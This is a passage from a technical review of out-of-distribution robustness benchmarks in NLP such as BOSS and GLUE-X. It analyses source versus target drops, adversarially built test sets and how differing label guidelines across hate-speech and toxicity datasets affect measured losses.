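Another approach is to have a second model predict the first one's mistakes. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, showed language models examples of a classifier's right and wrong answers, then asked whether the classifier's answers to new texts were likely to be correct. They used the predictions to rank 15 US cities by how well the classifier recognised offensive tweets from each. The rankings from the best predictor, Gemma-3-12B, had an average rank correlation of 0.635 with the true order.

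On 15 categories of Amazon reviews, however, Gemma's correlation was −0.015, and LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest, at 0.392. Rammouz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the narrower spread of true accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across product categories, compared with 2.8 across cities. Small errors in prediction could therefore easily change the order of the categories. When they artificially widened the gaps between domains, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.8.

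Looking inside the model may also help. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) predicts whether a model will get individual inputs right from the internal features that cause its answers. One such method gave the best predictions in 8 of 10 tests on inputs altered by changes such as typos, translation or rewording. Such methods require access to the model's internals and some knowledge of how it does the task.

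Even a model's score on one OOD dataset is an unreliable guide to its score on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tracked the scores of OLMo2 and OPT models on several OOD datasets during fine-tuning. After they controlled for ID performance, scores on two OOD datasets could be positively or negatively correlated, depending on the model.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that good predictions require some knowledge of the new domain, such as a sample of labelled data. The sample can be small. With 400 randomly chosen and labelled tweets, the margin of error for a model's accuracy on tweets from the same source would be at most about 5 points.

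## Does choosing hard test sets exaggerate the effect of a shift?

Hard test sets exaggerate the effect of a shift if the only measure is how far a model's score drops from its score on familiar data. Some datasets are hard for every model, even one trained on them. Published scores suggest that difficulty accounts for more than half of the drop on at least three of BOSS's shift pairs, although the remaining 11 to 23 points are a large loss.

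BOSS may exaggerate the effect of a shift because Yuan and colleagues preferred datasets on which their model scored badly. Calderon and colleagues name BOSS among the studies that measure robustness on especially hard data. They report the target drop alongside the source drop to account for this difficulty.

### Source drop and target drop

Calculating both drops takes three scores for each pair of domains:

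- SS, the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain
- ST, the score of the same model on the target domain
- TT, the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain

They give three differences:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

in-domain difference = SS − TT

Adding and subtracting TT in the definition of the source drop links them:

SS − ST = (SS − TT) + (TT − ST)

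source drop = in-domain difference + target drop

The in-domain difference is positive when the target is the harder domain. It can't reflect a failure to generalise, because both of its scores come from models tested on the same domain they were trained on.

Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, a source drop of 15 points in each case. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, so 10 of the 15 points are due to B being harder than A, and the target drop is 5. A model trained on C scores only 70 on C, 5 points below the model trained on A, so the target drop is −5 and training on C would not have helped.

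Calderon and colleagues complete this example with the other four shifts between the three domains:

| Shift | SS | TT | ST | In-domain difference | Source drop | Target drop | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 10 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 20 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
| B to A | 80 | 90 | 95 | −10 | −15 | −5 | No challenge |
| B to C | 80 | 70 | 65 | 10 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
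| C to A | 70 | 90 | 80 | −20 | −10 | 10 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 70 | 80 | 75 | −10 | −5 | 5 | Unobserved |

The signs of the two drops define the four scenarios. In the classic scenario both are positive, so the model does worse than at home and worse than a model trained on the target. In the observed scenario only the source drop is positive. The score falls, but a model trained on the target would do worse still. In the unobserved scenario only the target drop is positive. The score rises because the new domain is easier, which hides the fact that a model trained there would do better. Under "no challenge" both drops are negative. (An appendix to the paper defines this scenario the wrong way round, but the main text and the example agree with the table.)

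A negative target drop seems odd because training on the target should help. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model trained on graduate-level mathematics problems may do better on school exercises than a model trained on the exercises. A model trained on the exercises can also do better on the graduate set than one trained on that set, if the set contains some warm-up questions and the rest is so hard that a model trained on it never learns the basics.

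A small training set can have the same effect. *MultiQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) trained a BERT model on 75,000 trivia questions. It answered 60.7% of unseen trivia questions exactly right, but only 35.4% of the questions in CQ, a set of real web queries, so the source drop is 25.3 points. But CQ has only about 1,300 training examples, and a model trained on those got 30.8%, so the target drop is −4.6 points.

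If every domain serves as both source and target, the in-domain differences cancel out and the two drops have the same average, which is 2.5 points in the table. Testing only on harder targets leaves A to B, A to C and B to C. The average source drop then rises to 15 points, while the average target drop falls to 1.7. BOSS has one source per task, so its in-domain differences don't cancel out.

### The results of Calderon and colleagues

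The study covers seven tasks, with five or six domains for most of them and equal amounts of training data for the domains within a task. Calderon and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models and prompted nine others, and counted more than 14,000 shifts over all models and settings. These are the results for a large fine-tuned model on each task, DeBERTa-large for the first four and T5-large for the rest:

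| Task | Average at home | Average on other domains | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.2 | 94.1 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Inference | 90.4 | 88.9 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Sentiment about specific features | 72.0 | 50.2 | 21.8 | 35.5 | 34.5 |
| Question answering | 74.5 | 74.1 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Writing questions | 77.4 | 77.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
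| Summarising | 62.4 | 61.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Writing titles | 66.5 | 65.2 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

Scores are F1 for the first four tasks and BERTScore for the writing tasks. BERTScore measures how close a generated text is in meaning to a reference text.

Most average drops are small, but the models have a real problem with new domains. The classic scenario was the most common for fine-tuned models and made up more than half of the shifts in most tasks. Many other shifts were "unobserved", so a study that measured only the source drop would have missed them.

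The source drop mostly followed the difficulty of the target. For inference, the in-domain difference explained 83% of the variance in the source drop but only 6% of the variance in the target drop. The figures were 96% and 2% for writing questions, and 34% and 8% for sentiment.

The in-domain difference is part of the source drop by definition, so the two are bound to be related. If the target drop were exactly 20 points on every shift, the in-domain difference would explain 100% of the variance in the source drop, even though every model lost 20 points to the shift. The 83% for inference therefore means that target drops varied little between pairs of genres, not that difficulty caused 83% of the loss.

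Calderon and colleagues also prove when the target drop is the steadier of the two measures. If source and target are drawn independently from the same collection of domains, SS and TT have the same variance, and

Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 × [Cov(TT, ST) − Cov(SS, ST)]

The source drop varies more than the target drop whenever a model's score on a new domain (ST) depends more on how hard that domain is (measured by TT) than on how well the model did on its original domain (SS). That was true of most tasks. In natural language inference, ST had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with TT and −0.28 with SS. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting both drops, or the target drop if only one is available.

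The difference between the measures was most striking for models given four worked examples in their prompts, for which the source is the domain of the examples. On sentiment about specific features, GPT-3.5 had a worst source drop of 37.0 points and a worst target drop of 2.4. For the best fine-tuned model on the same three domains, the corresponding drops were 35.3 and 32.4. The source drop alone barely distinguishes GPT-3.5, which did worse on some domains whichever examples it received, from the fine-tuned model, which did much worse when trained on a different domain from the one it was tested on.

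Calderon and colleagues conclude that earlier work made the problem look worse than it is by using challenging data and measuring only the source drop. But their own domains are similar to one another. The inference domains are five MNLI genres, and the question-answering domains are SQuAD topics. They chose similar domains to avoid differences in annotation guidelines and class balance, and they expect larger losses when those differences exist.

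Two of their results support that expectation. Sentiment about specific features, the task for which they merged several existing datasets, has by far the largest target drops. In another experiment, they let the share of unanswerable questions range from 5% to 40% across SQuAD topics instead of keeping it at 20%. RoBERTa-large's average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but its worst target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6. Their finding that the problem is "generally milder" therefore applies to shifts between similar domains, while BOSS's shifts are mostly between quite different datasets.

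### Estimated target drops for BOSS

BOSS's main results give source drops. Estimating target drops requires finding scores for models that other researchers trained on BOSS's OOD datasets.

| Shift pair | Model | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | In-domain difference | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI to ANLI | RoBERTa-large | 90.3 | 32.4 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 35.1 | 22.8 |
| MNLI to WANLI | RoBERTa-large | 90.3 | 64.6 | 75.4 | 25.7 | 14.9 | 10.8 |
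| SQuAD to NewsQA | BERT-base | 78.0 | 31.8 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 32.0 | 14.2 |
| Amazon to DynaSent | T5; ELECTRA-large for TT | 90.9 | 47.4 | 84.7 | 43.6 | 6.2 | 37.4 |

The two inference estimates are the most reliable. Both come from *WANLI* (2022), which introduced the WANLI dataset and used RoBERTa-large throughout. That model's scores on the two OOD sets are also within 4 points of those of BOSS's T5 model. However, MNLI has about 393,000 training examples and WANLI has 103,000, so a larger WANLI training set might have raised TT and with it the target drop.

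About 60% of the loss on each inference pair comes from the difficulty of the new data. ANLI is difficult partly because of how it was collected. In later rounds, the models that annotators tried to fool had been trained on ANLI data from earlier rounds, so annotators were also writing items that would defeat a model trained on ANLI.

RoBERTa-large was also used to make WANLI, which kept machine-written examples on which the model was uncertain after training on MNLI. The estimate doesn't seem to depend on this, because T5-base, which wasn't used in the selection, has the same target drop as RoBERTa-large, 10.8 points. T5-base scored 61.72 on WANLI after training on MNLI and 72.56 after training on WANLI.

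The NewsQA estimate comes from Talmor and Berant, who trained on 75,000 examples from each dataset. Their model, BERT-base, is older than T5, and they measured exact match, which gives lower scores than the F1 used in BOSS. But two even older models had similar target drops. DocQA lost 13.1 points of exact match in the same study, and BiDAF lost 13.2 points of F1 in *Two-Stage Synthesis Networks for Transfer Learning in Machine Comprehension* (2017). Because all three models had similar drops, a target drop of this size is plausible for T5 as well.

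Talmor and Berant's results also include SearchQA, where the source drop is 69.6 points and the target drop is 43.8. We can infer little about BOSS from these figures, because BERT-base got only 8.4% of the SearchQA answers exactly right after training on SQuAD, while T5 got an F1 of 37.47 in BOSS. The change of metric is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

DynaSent gives the opposite result to the inference pairs. Beno (2025), in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, fine-tuned ELECTRA-large on a mixture of DynaSent and SST, and it scored 86.2 on DynaSent's first round of test data and 77.3 on its second. BOSS's 4,320 test items match the two rounds combined, 3,600 and 720, so the weighted average is

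(3,600 × 86.2 + 720 × 77.3) / 4,320 = 84.7

The target drop is then about 37 of the 44 points. This estimate is rougher than the others because the models differ and ELECTRA was trained on 102,000 examples and T5 on 30,000. Beno also reports F1 averaged over the classes instead of accuracy, though the two should be close because the classes are balanced. Even if a T5 model trained on DynaSent scored 10 points lower than ELECTRA, the target drop would still be 27 points, more than half of the loss.

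A model trained on the target dataset also learns how that dataset's annotators applied the labels, such as which sentences they called neutral. A large drop on the target can therefore come from differences in labelling as well as from unfamiliar text.

### Tests made from one model's errors

DynaSent has a further problem that the target drop doesn't remove. The paper chose its test items using the answers of particular models, so a new model's score depends on how closely it resembles those models.

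In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) began with Model 0, a RoBERTa model trained on 3.8 million examples, three million of them Amazon reviews. For the first round, they collected sentences from Yelp reviews, favouring those where Model 0's answer conflicted with the star rating, and had five people label each one. They then designed a test set so that Model 0 would score exactly 33.3, the level of guessing. For the second round, they trained Model 1, adding the first-round data, and asked crowdworkers to edit sentences until Model 1 gave a wrong answer. They designed the second-round test set so that Model 1 would also score 33.3.

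| Model | First-round test | Second-round test |
|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 33.3 | 56.8 |
| Model 1 | 81.4 | 33.3 |
| People | 88.0 | 90.0 |

On the second-round test, the older model, Model 0, beats the newer Model 1 by 23.5 points because the crowdworkers were looking for Model 1's mistakes. The gap is not evidence that Model 0 is better at sentiment analysis.

The same effect lowers scores in BOSS. T5 learned sentiment from Amazon reviews, as Model 0 mostly did, so it probably shares many of Model 0's errors. It is unclear how much the selection lowers T5's score. Model 0 would average about 37 over both rounds, about 10 points below T5's 47.38, but T5 may be ahead because it is a better model or because it makes different mistakes. GPT-4o, which had no part in the selection, scored about 80 on both rounds in Beno's tests when given only an instruction. But it is a far more capable model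 than T5, so its score doesn't show how much the selection affects T5 either.

When a test set consists of questions that one model got wrong, a second model's score depends on how many errors the two share. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the test consists of the 100 that the first model missed. The first model scores zero. The second scores 90% if it missed 10 of those questions and 40% if it missed 60, although its accuracy on the full thousand is 90% in both cases.

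BOSS also selects whole datasets by one model's results. It used T5's scores to decide which sentiment datasets to keep, then reused those scores as the plain fine-tuning baseline for comparing robustness methods. If T5 had scored low on a dataset partly by bad luck, plain fine-tuning would look worse than it is, and the other methods would look better by comparison. The risk is small for sentiment, since T5 scored at least 14 points lower on each of the three chosen datasets than on any of the rejected ones.

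### Bowman and Dahl on hard tests

Yuan and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl (2021), *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, to support choosing challenging shifts. The paper supports them only in part, because it calls for test sets that are "much harder and/or much larger" but opposes using adversarial OOD sets to achieve this.

The argument for difficulty is statistical. When models score near the top of a test, the differences between them are small, and small differences take many items to detect. Bowman and Dahl compare a rise from 80% to 81% with a rise from 98% to 98.1%. Each removes a twentieth of the errors. A few thousand items are enough to detect the first, and they estimate that the second needs a hundred times as many. That estimate looks too high. For a gap of d between two accuracies near p, the number of items needed is roughly proportional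 to

p(1 − p) / d²

which gives a ratio of about 12, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. Even so, a twelvefold increase is expensive. Bowman and Dahl calculate that 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial sets because a low score doesn't make a test valid. Keeping only the items that one model gets wrong removes those that test skills it has already mastered, so a later model could lose those skills without losing any points. It also rewards researchers for building models that are "different without being better", since a new model's own errors are missing from the test. Bowman and Dahl would instead keep training and test data from the same source and improve the data, for example by having experts add examples that crowdworkers tend to miss. They see a place for adversarial testing in occasional competitions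 where people try to defeat several systems and compare how hard each one is to fool.

This criticism applies to DynaSent, ANLI and AdversarialQA, and to AdvCivil, whose texts come from an automatic attack on a model. It applies much less to SemEval, NewsQA or ContractNLI, which may be hard but don't consist of one model's errors. Bowman and Dahl also had a different goal from BOSS. They wanted to measure how well a model handles a task within one domain, and such a test can't show what happens when the domain changes.

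### Why hard sets are still useful

Yuan and colleagues preferred hard datasets because easy ones, such as IMDb, can't distinguish between good models. When two methods are tested on the same hard dataset, its difficulty affects both, so the comparison can be fair even if the drop in score from the source dataset overstates the effect of the shift.

The source drop also shows how much performance a user would lose in practice. If a company tested BOSS's T5 model on reviews and then applied it to tweets, the model's score would fall by 41 points, whether or not tweets are harder in general. The target drop shows how much of that loss the company could recover by labelling tweets and training on them.

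Researchers need enough labelled target data to train a second model before they can calculate the target drop, and BOSS often has too little. AdvCivil has only 823 items in all. The BOSS versions of SemEval and SST have 6,000 and 4,004 training examples, compared with 30,000 for Amazon. A model trained on so few tweets might score low for lack of data, as the one trained on CQ did, and the target drop would then be too small. Researchers could reduce this problem by cutting the source and target training sets to the same size, though this would produce weaker models on both.

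## How much of the loss comes from datasets labelling things differently?

How much of the loss comes from labelling differences is unknown, because neither Yuan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured it. The share is probably largest in toxicity detection and named entity recognition, where the training and test labels clearly differ in meaning. Recent work on hate speech suggests that a model trained on many datasets loses about 5 points on a new one, but labelling differences are only one possible cause.

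Annotation guidelines are the instructions that tell human labellers what each label means. If two datasets have different guidelines, a model can apply what it learned correctly and still lose marks. Suppose there are two classes, and a model labels a share a of the new texts correctly by the guidelines of its training data. If the new guidelines reverse the label of a share r of those texts, and the model's errors are unrelated to the reversals, then

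score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

If a is 0.87 and r is 0.2, the score is 0.696 + 0.026, or about 72%. The model appears to lose 15 points even though it handles the new texts as well as the old ones. The target drop doesn't correct for this, because it also includes labelling differences.

### What the labels mean in each suite

Civil Comments gives each comment a toxicity score, which is the share of annotators who found it toxic. Yuan and colleagues count a comment as toxic if the score is at least 0.5, so a comment that four out of ten annotators found toxic is labelled non-toxic. The annotators probably had a broad idea of toxicity. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, quote an influential definition from 2018: "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion". The definition's lead author, Lucas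 Dixon, also co-wrote the paper on Civil Comments.

Implicit Hate has a narrower subject, hate speech, which attacks people because of an identity such as their religion or ethnicity. Its labels are "not hate", "implicit hate" and "explicit hate", and BOSS merges the last two into "toxic". "Shut up, you moron" is toxic by the broad definition but is not hate speech, so a model that learned Civil Comments perfectly could be marked wrong for calling it toxic. ToxiGen's statements are all about minority groups, so this conflict should be rarer there.

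BOSS's own figures are weak evidence that labelling differences contribute to the loss. T5 averaged 80.5 on OLID and HSOL, two candidate datasets whose positive class includes offensive language in general, and 71.9 on the four whose positive class mainly covers hostility to groups. But two of those four, Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, also contain a lot of subtle toxicity. Without them, the average rises to 77.4, so subtlety may explain more of the gap than the difference in definitions does. AdvCivil takes its labels from Civil Comments, so different guidelines can't explain the loss there, although a different share of toxic comments might.

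The named-entity datasets use different sets of labels. Few-NERD has eight broad types: person, location, organisation, building, art, product, event and miscellaneous. CoNLL has only four: person, location, organisation and miscellaneous. Yuan and colleagues describe two ways of matching them. When choosing datasets, they reduced everything to CoNLL's four types. In later experiments they kept Few-NERD's types and left CoNLL's labels unchanged, so a model is marked wrong for labelling *Hamlet* as art in CoNLL. However, the paper reports the same scores for both stages, to two decimal places. Two different schemes would almost certainly give different scores, so it is unclear which one the results reflect.

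E-NER, the set of legal documents, has a similar problem, because BOSS uses a version that treats all legal entities as miscellaneous. If these include courts, a model that calls the Supreme Court an organisation is marked wrong. WNUT has no type for events, so a model can lose marks for recognising the name of a festival. Some mappings are also arbitrary. For CrossNER, which BOSS tested but did not keep, Yuan and colleagues mapped songs and books to art, but albums and magazines to product.

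In natural language inference, some datasets have two labels and others three. BioNLI and DocNLI have only "entailed" and "not entailed", so a model trained on them could not learn to tell neutral from contradiction. A three-label model tested on them can confuse the two without losing marks if either counts as "not entailed", which may be one reason why T5 scored above 75% on both datasets. GLUE-X avoids this mismatch by testing models trained on RTE, which has two labels, only on other two-label datasets.

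Annotators of different datasets can apply the same three labels differently. The sentences "A woman is sitting on a bench" and "A woman is standing at a bus stop" contradict each other if they describe the same woman at the same moment, but the label is neutral if they may describe two women. An annotator thinking of a single photograph, as for SNLI's image captions, is more likely to choose contradiction.

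In sentiment analysis, the Amazon labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, while other people labelled the tweets. BOSS also discards reviews with two or four stars, so T5's training data had no mildly positive or mildly negative reviews. The closest training example to a tweet about a "decent" update may be a three-star review, and T5 may label the tweet "neutral" where the annotators chose "positive". BOSS removed the mild sentences from SST as well, and T5 lost only 16 points there, compared with 41 on the tweets. This is weak evidence that the missing mild reviews contribute to the loss on tweets, because the two test sets differ in many other ways.

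Yang and colleagues required each test set in GLUE-X to have the same label types as the training set, but that doesn't guarantee the same meaning. "Paraphrase" may mean that two news sentences report the same facts, or that two questions have the same answer. For sentence similarity, they rounded SICK's decimal ratings to five whole numbers, so 2.4 and 2.6 become 2 and 3. If they scored the results by correlation, as GLUE does, this matters little. Rounding adds an error with a variance of about 1/12, so if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation shrinks by a factor of

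√(1 / (1 + 1/12)) = 0.96

A correlation of 0.85 would become 0.82. Correlation is also unaffected by a uniform difference in strictness, such as annotators on one dataset rating every pair half a point lower.

### Evidence from hate speech datasets

Hate speech researchers have studied this problem for years. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) compared the guidelines of four widely used Twitter datasets.

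| Dataset | Who the target must be | Rule on offensive words |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem | A minority | A sexist or racial slur is enough to count as hate |
| Davidson | A group or its members | An offensive word is not enough without the right context |
| Founta | A person or group attacked for an attribute such as race, religion or disability | None given |
| Basile | Women or immigrants | Offensive language alone does not count |

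A tweet that humiliates disabled people counts as hate speech in Founta but not in Basile. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that such differences create "essentially different tasks".

Models transfer badly between these datasets. In one study from the review, BERT models trained on one of four Twitter datasets lost 2 to 30 points of macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) when tested on the others. All the texts came from Twitter, so a change of platform can't explain the loss.

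Guidelines may not explain all of the loss either, because the researchers also chose their tweets in different ways. Some searched for slurs, others for neutral words or users known to post hate speech. Two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in the Waseem dataset, so a model can do well on it by learning their style. Another study found that models trained on any one of three datasets, from Wikipedia, Twitter and Usenet, scored above 70 on the other two, while pairings with other datasets gave scores of around 60 or less. The study attributed this to the three datasets having more explicit abuse and less biased sampling.

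Fortuna and colleagues (2020), whose work Yin and Zubiaga describe, compared classes by averaging the word embeddings of the texts in each. Davidson's "hate speech" was very different from Waseem's and relatively close to Basile's, which fits the poor transfer between those first two datasets in other studies. But the embeddings reflect which tweets each team collected as well as how it labelled them. In a later study, Fortuna and colleagues found that the nature of the categories was one of the main influences on generalisation.

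If differences in guidelines were the main cause of the losses, models should transfer better between datasets with similar definitions. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) tested this on six datasets. They broke each published definition into parts, such as which groups can be targets and whether slurs or stereotypes count. For example, "white men are trash" can be hate speech in HateXplain, whose definition includes dominant groups, but not in the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset (DGHS), which excludes them. They trained two kinds of model on each dataset, with five runs each, and tested them on the other datasets and on HateCheck, a set of 2,968 simple sentences.

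Similar definitions did not lead to better transfer. Models trained on DGHS did best everywhere, finding 90% of the hate speech in Davidson and 95% in HateXplain. However, these figures don't account for false alarms. Just over half of DGHS is hate speech, compared with 6% of Davidson, so models trained on DGHS may just label more text as hate speech.

Khurana and colleagues also found that most models did not follow the definition of their own training data. The DGHS definition excludes white people as targets, yet models trained on DGHS flagged attacks on them. One reason may be that annotators apply definitions inconsistently. In another dataset, one comment calling men trash is labelled "hate" but two similar ones are not. A published definition is therefore a poor guide to what a model learns, and most of the six datasets came without public guidelines.

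Removing the "offensive" class from three training datasets had a clearer effect. Accuracy rose for most parts of the definitions on HateCheck, which labels sentences only as hateful or non-hateful. This suggests that mismatched classes caused some of the errors, although the researchers also raised the share of hateful examples in one dataset from a tenth to a third.

### How much the mapping can change a score

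The treatment of offensive posts still varies in 2026. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges HateXplain's offensive posts into "hate", while *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) leaves them out. Khurana and colleagues give the shares in HateXplain as 29.5% hate, 27.2% offensive, 38.8% normal and 4.5% undecided. Suppose a model finds all the hate and nothing else. If the offensive posts are left out, it scores 100%. If they count as hate, its score without the undecided posts is

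(29.5 + 38.8) / 95.5 = 71.5%

The choice of mapping alone changes the score by 28 points.

Label mappings can be inconsistent within a single paper. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, a tweet from Davidson counts as hate if most annotators called it offensive and at least one called it hate. Such tweets make up 69.8% of the paper's hate examples from Davidson. A HateXplain post with the same votes, two for offensive and one for hate, is missing from the data. A model trained on one dataset and tested on the other is therefore scored by a different rule, even when the annotators voted the same way. *PersonaHate* (2026) also compares models across datasets with different labelling schemes, one of which grades hate speech by severity.

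### A model trained on 36 datasets

In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) kept each dataset's own labels instead of merging them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets. Each example came with a question, such as whether the text is "hateful". For comparison, they trained other models, each without the training data of one test dataset.

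Averaged over 17 tasks, the untrained model scored 50.4, the models without the relevant dataset scored 56.4, and the full model scored 70.3. Part of the last gain has little to do with guidelines, because some tasks had categories that appeared in no other dataset. On the five tasks that ask only whether a text is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynous, a dataset's own training data was worth less:

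| Dataset | Without its training data | With its training data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 2.6 |
| EDOS | 76.0 | 83.7 | 7.7 |
| HASOC19 | 70.3 | 76.7 | 6.4 |
| HatEval19 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 4.3 |
| OffensEval20 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 4.0 |

The average gain of 5.0 points includes everything a model can learn from a dataset's own examples, such as its topics and slang, so differences in labelling guidelines probably account for less than 5 points here. Labelling differences may account for more of the losses in BOSS, because T5 was trained on one dataset with one set of guidelines and could not learn that "toxic" has several meanings.

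A dataset's own training data doesn't always help. On HatEval (the Basile dataset), the full model scored 56.8, slightly below the untrained model's 58.1, while GPT-5 mini scored 66.8 with only a prompt. One possible reason, reported in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, is that tweets with certain hashtags or terms carry the hate label at different rates in HatEval's official training and test sets. Labelling may therefore vary even within data treated as ID.

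Edman and colleagues also found a direct sign of disagreement while removing duplicates. After they reduced the labels to two classes, only 75 examples involved a text with conflicting labels in different datasets. But they don't report how many texts the datasets shared, so the rate of disagreement is unknown.

### Evidence for inference and entities

For natural language inference, the shift from MNLI to SNLI gives a rough idea of the effect. T5 lost only 2.1 points from all causes combined, so unless SNLI's texts are much easier, the two datasets must apply their labels in much the same way. This result doesn't show how much labelling differences contribute to the losses on ContractNLI and ANLI, which exceed 50 points.

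In another experiment relevant to both tasks, Yuan and colleagues gave two OpenAI models worked examples in the prompt, taken from either the ID dataset or the training section of the OOD dataset. If unfamiliar labelling caused many errors, examples from the OOD dataset should help by showing how its annotators used the labels.

| OOD dataset | text-davinci-003: ID examples | OOD examples | gpt-3.5-turbo: ID examples | OOD examples |
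|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 50.88 | 49.91 | 49.47 | 49.72 |
| WANLI | 53.32 | 53.06 | 49.47 | 49.46 |
| CoNLL | 57.08 | 55.83 | 57.02 | 56.12 |
| WNUT | 42.10 | 40.71 | 35.25 | 36.38 |
| ToxiGen | 77.00 | 75.29 | 76.07 | 73.90 |
| NewsQA | 54.79 | 56.15 | 50.37 | 56.63 |

For inference and entities, no score changed by more than 1.4 points, and on ToxiGen the OOD examples made both models slightly worse. Only question answering improved, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to differences in text length or question style. The results suggest that labelling differences were not the main problem for these two models. But a few examples may not be enough to convey a guideline, especially for rare entity types, and a fine-tuned T5 model depends much more on the labels it trained on.

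### Separating labelling from generalisation

The most direct method is to relabel a sample of the OOD data by the guidelines of the ID dataset. Let SS be the model's score on the ID data, ST its score on the OOD sample with the original labels, and ST* its score on the same sample with the new labels. Then

SS − ST = (SS − ST*) + (ST* − ST)

If the scores are 90, 60 and 78, the source drop is 30 points, of which 18 come from labelling and 12 from the texts. A few hundred items would be enough to detect an effect of that size. The new annotators should also relabel some ID data, since they may apply the guidelines differently from the original annotators. The main obstacle is that many datasets have no public labelling guidelines.

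A second method is to have people who know only the ID guidelines label OOD texts. If they agree with one another but not with the OOD labels, those labels probably follow a different rule. GLUE-X partly did this for its human baseline, showing annotators instructions and examples from the ID dataset before they labelled OOD texts. They averaged 80.14, so even careful readers may be unable to get about 20 of the 100 points.

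That doesn't mean a fifth of the labels follow different guidelines, because hard texts and careless mistakes also lower human scores, and a few examples can't convey every rule. Yang and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed on an answer that the dataset counts as wrong, which would be the most useful figure. Yuan and colleagues have no human baseline for BOSS.

A confusion matrix, which counts how often a model gives each answer for each correct label, can point to labelling differences with almost no extra work. If a sentiment model makes 70 errors on tweets and 60 of them are positive or negative tweets it called neutral, the two datasets may define "neutral" differently. The same pattern would appear if the model didn't understand the tweets and defaulted to "neutral", so someone still has to read the misclassified tweets. For natural language inference, a researcher can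 merge the neutral and contradiction labels and measure how much more the score rises than it would for random guessing, which also improves with fewer classes.

New test data can also follow a single definition from the start. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses language models to write posts from one structured definition of hate speech. It includes eight hand-checked tests of about 1,000 posts each, covering cases such as targets missing from the training data. A loss on these tests can't come from a change of definition, though synthetic posts may differ from real ones in other ways.

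In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) split hate-speech detection into two steps. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur or merely quotes someone else's hate speech. A small decision tree then turns the answers into a label, using rules learned from one dataset. They report that this method scores lower than ordinary fine-tuning does on familiar data, but that its scores are more stable across datasets. The design would also let researchers retrain only the tree on a new dataset's labels. Because the model's answers would stay the same, any improvement would come mainly from learning the new labelling rule.

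Putting the new guidelines in the prompt is even simpler. Girón and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing parts of a definition substantially changed a language model's answers. Edman and colleagues did not try this because the guidelines for many of their datasets were unavailable.

### Should a change of labelling count as a shift?

Labelling differences arguably belong in the tests. A company that trains a model on Civil Comments and uses it on its own forum will have its own rules about what to remove, and users will see every mismatch as an error. Berezin and colleagues point out that the same remark can be legally protected, break a platform's rules, and be labelled toxic in one dataset and harmless in another, without anyone being inconsistent. On this view, there is no neutral definition for a test to hold fixed, and a benchmark that removed all such differences would make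 deployment look easier than it is.

This justifies including the loss in an estimate of how a system will perform, but not calling it a failure to generalise. A model trained only on Civil Comments can't learn from that data that another forum permits personal insults, however well it recognises them. Better training on the same data can't supply that rule, but a sentence in a prompt or a small set of new labels might. Berezin and colleagues ask developers to state which norms a system applies. The distinction also matters for comparing methods on BOSS, because a method can gain points on Implicit Hate just by making a model less likely to label anything toxic.

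## Did earlier choices of test set overstate or understate robustness?

Earlier choices of test set overstated robustness for some tasks and understated it for others. Sentiment analysis researchers mostly tested models on other kinds of review, which made the models look more robust than they are on tweets or other unfamiliar text. Natural language inference researchers more often used datasets built to expose weaknesses, which made models look less robust than they are on ordinary text. The best-controlled study, on question answering, avoided both problems and found average losses of 4 to 17 points.

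### How researchers chose shift pairs before the suites

Yuan and colleagues list 25 earlier papers and the datasets each one used. They picked the papers from the references of two review articles, so the list is not a random sample, but it shows which datasets were common.

| Task | Papers | Typical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 9 | Five use only ordinary reviews, from SST, IMDb, Yelp or Amazon; three include tweets; one uses edited film reviews |
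| Natural language inference | 12 | Nine include a set built to be difficult, such as HANS or ANLI; three use only sets such as SNLI and SICK |
| Question answering | 7 | SQuAD with NewsQA, SearchQA, TriviaQA or SQuAD Shifts |
| Toxicity detection | 2 | Wikipedia comments, then tweets |
| Named entity recognition | 2 | CoNLL, then CrossNER |

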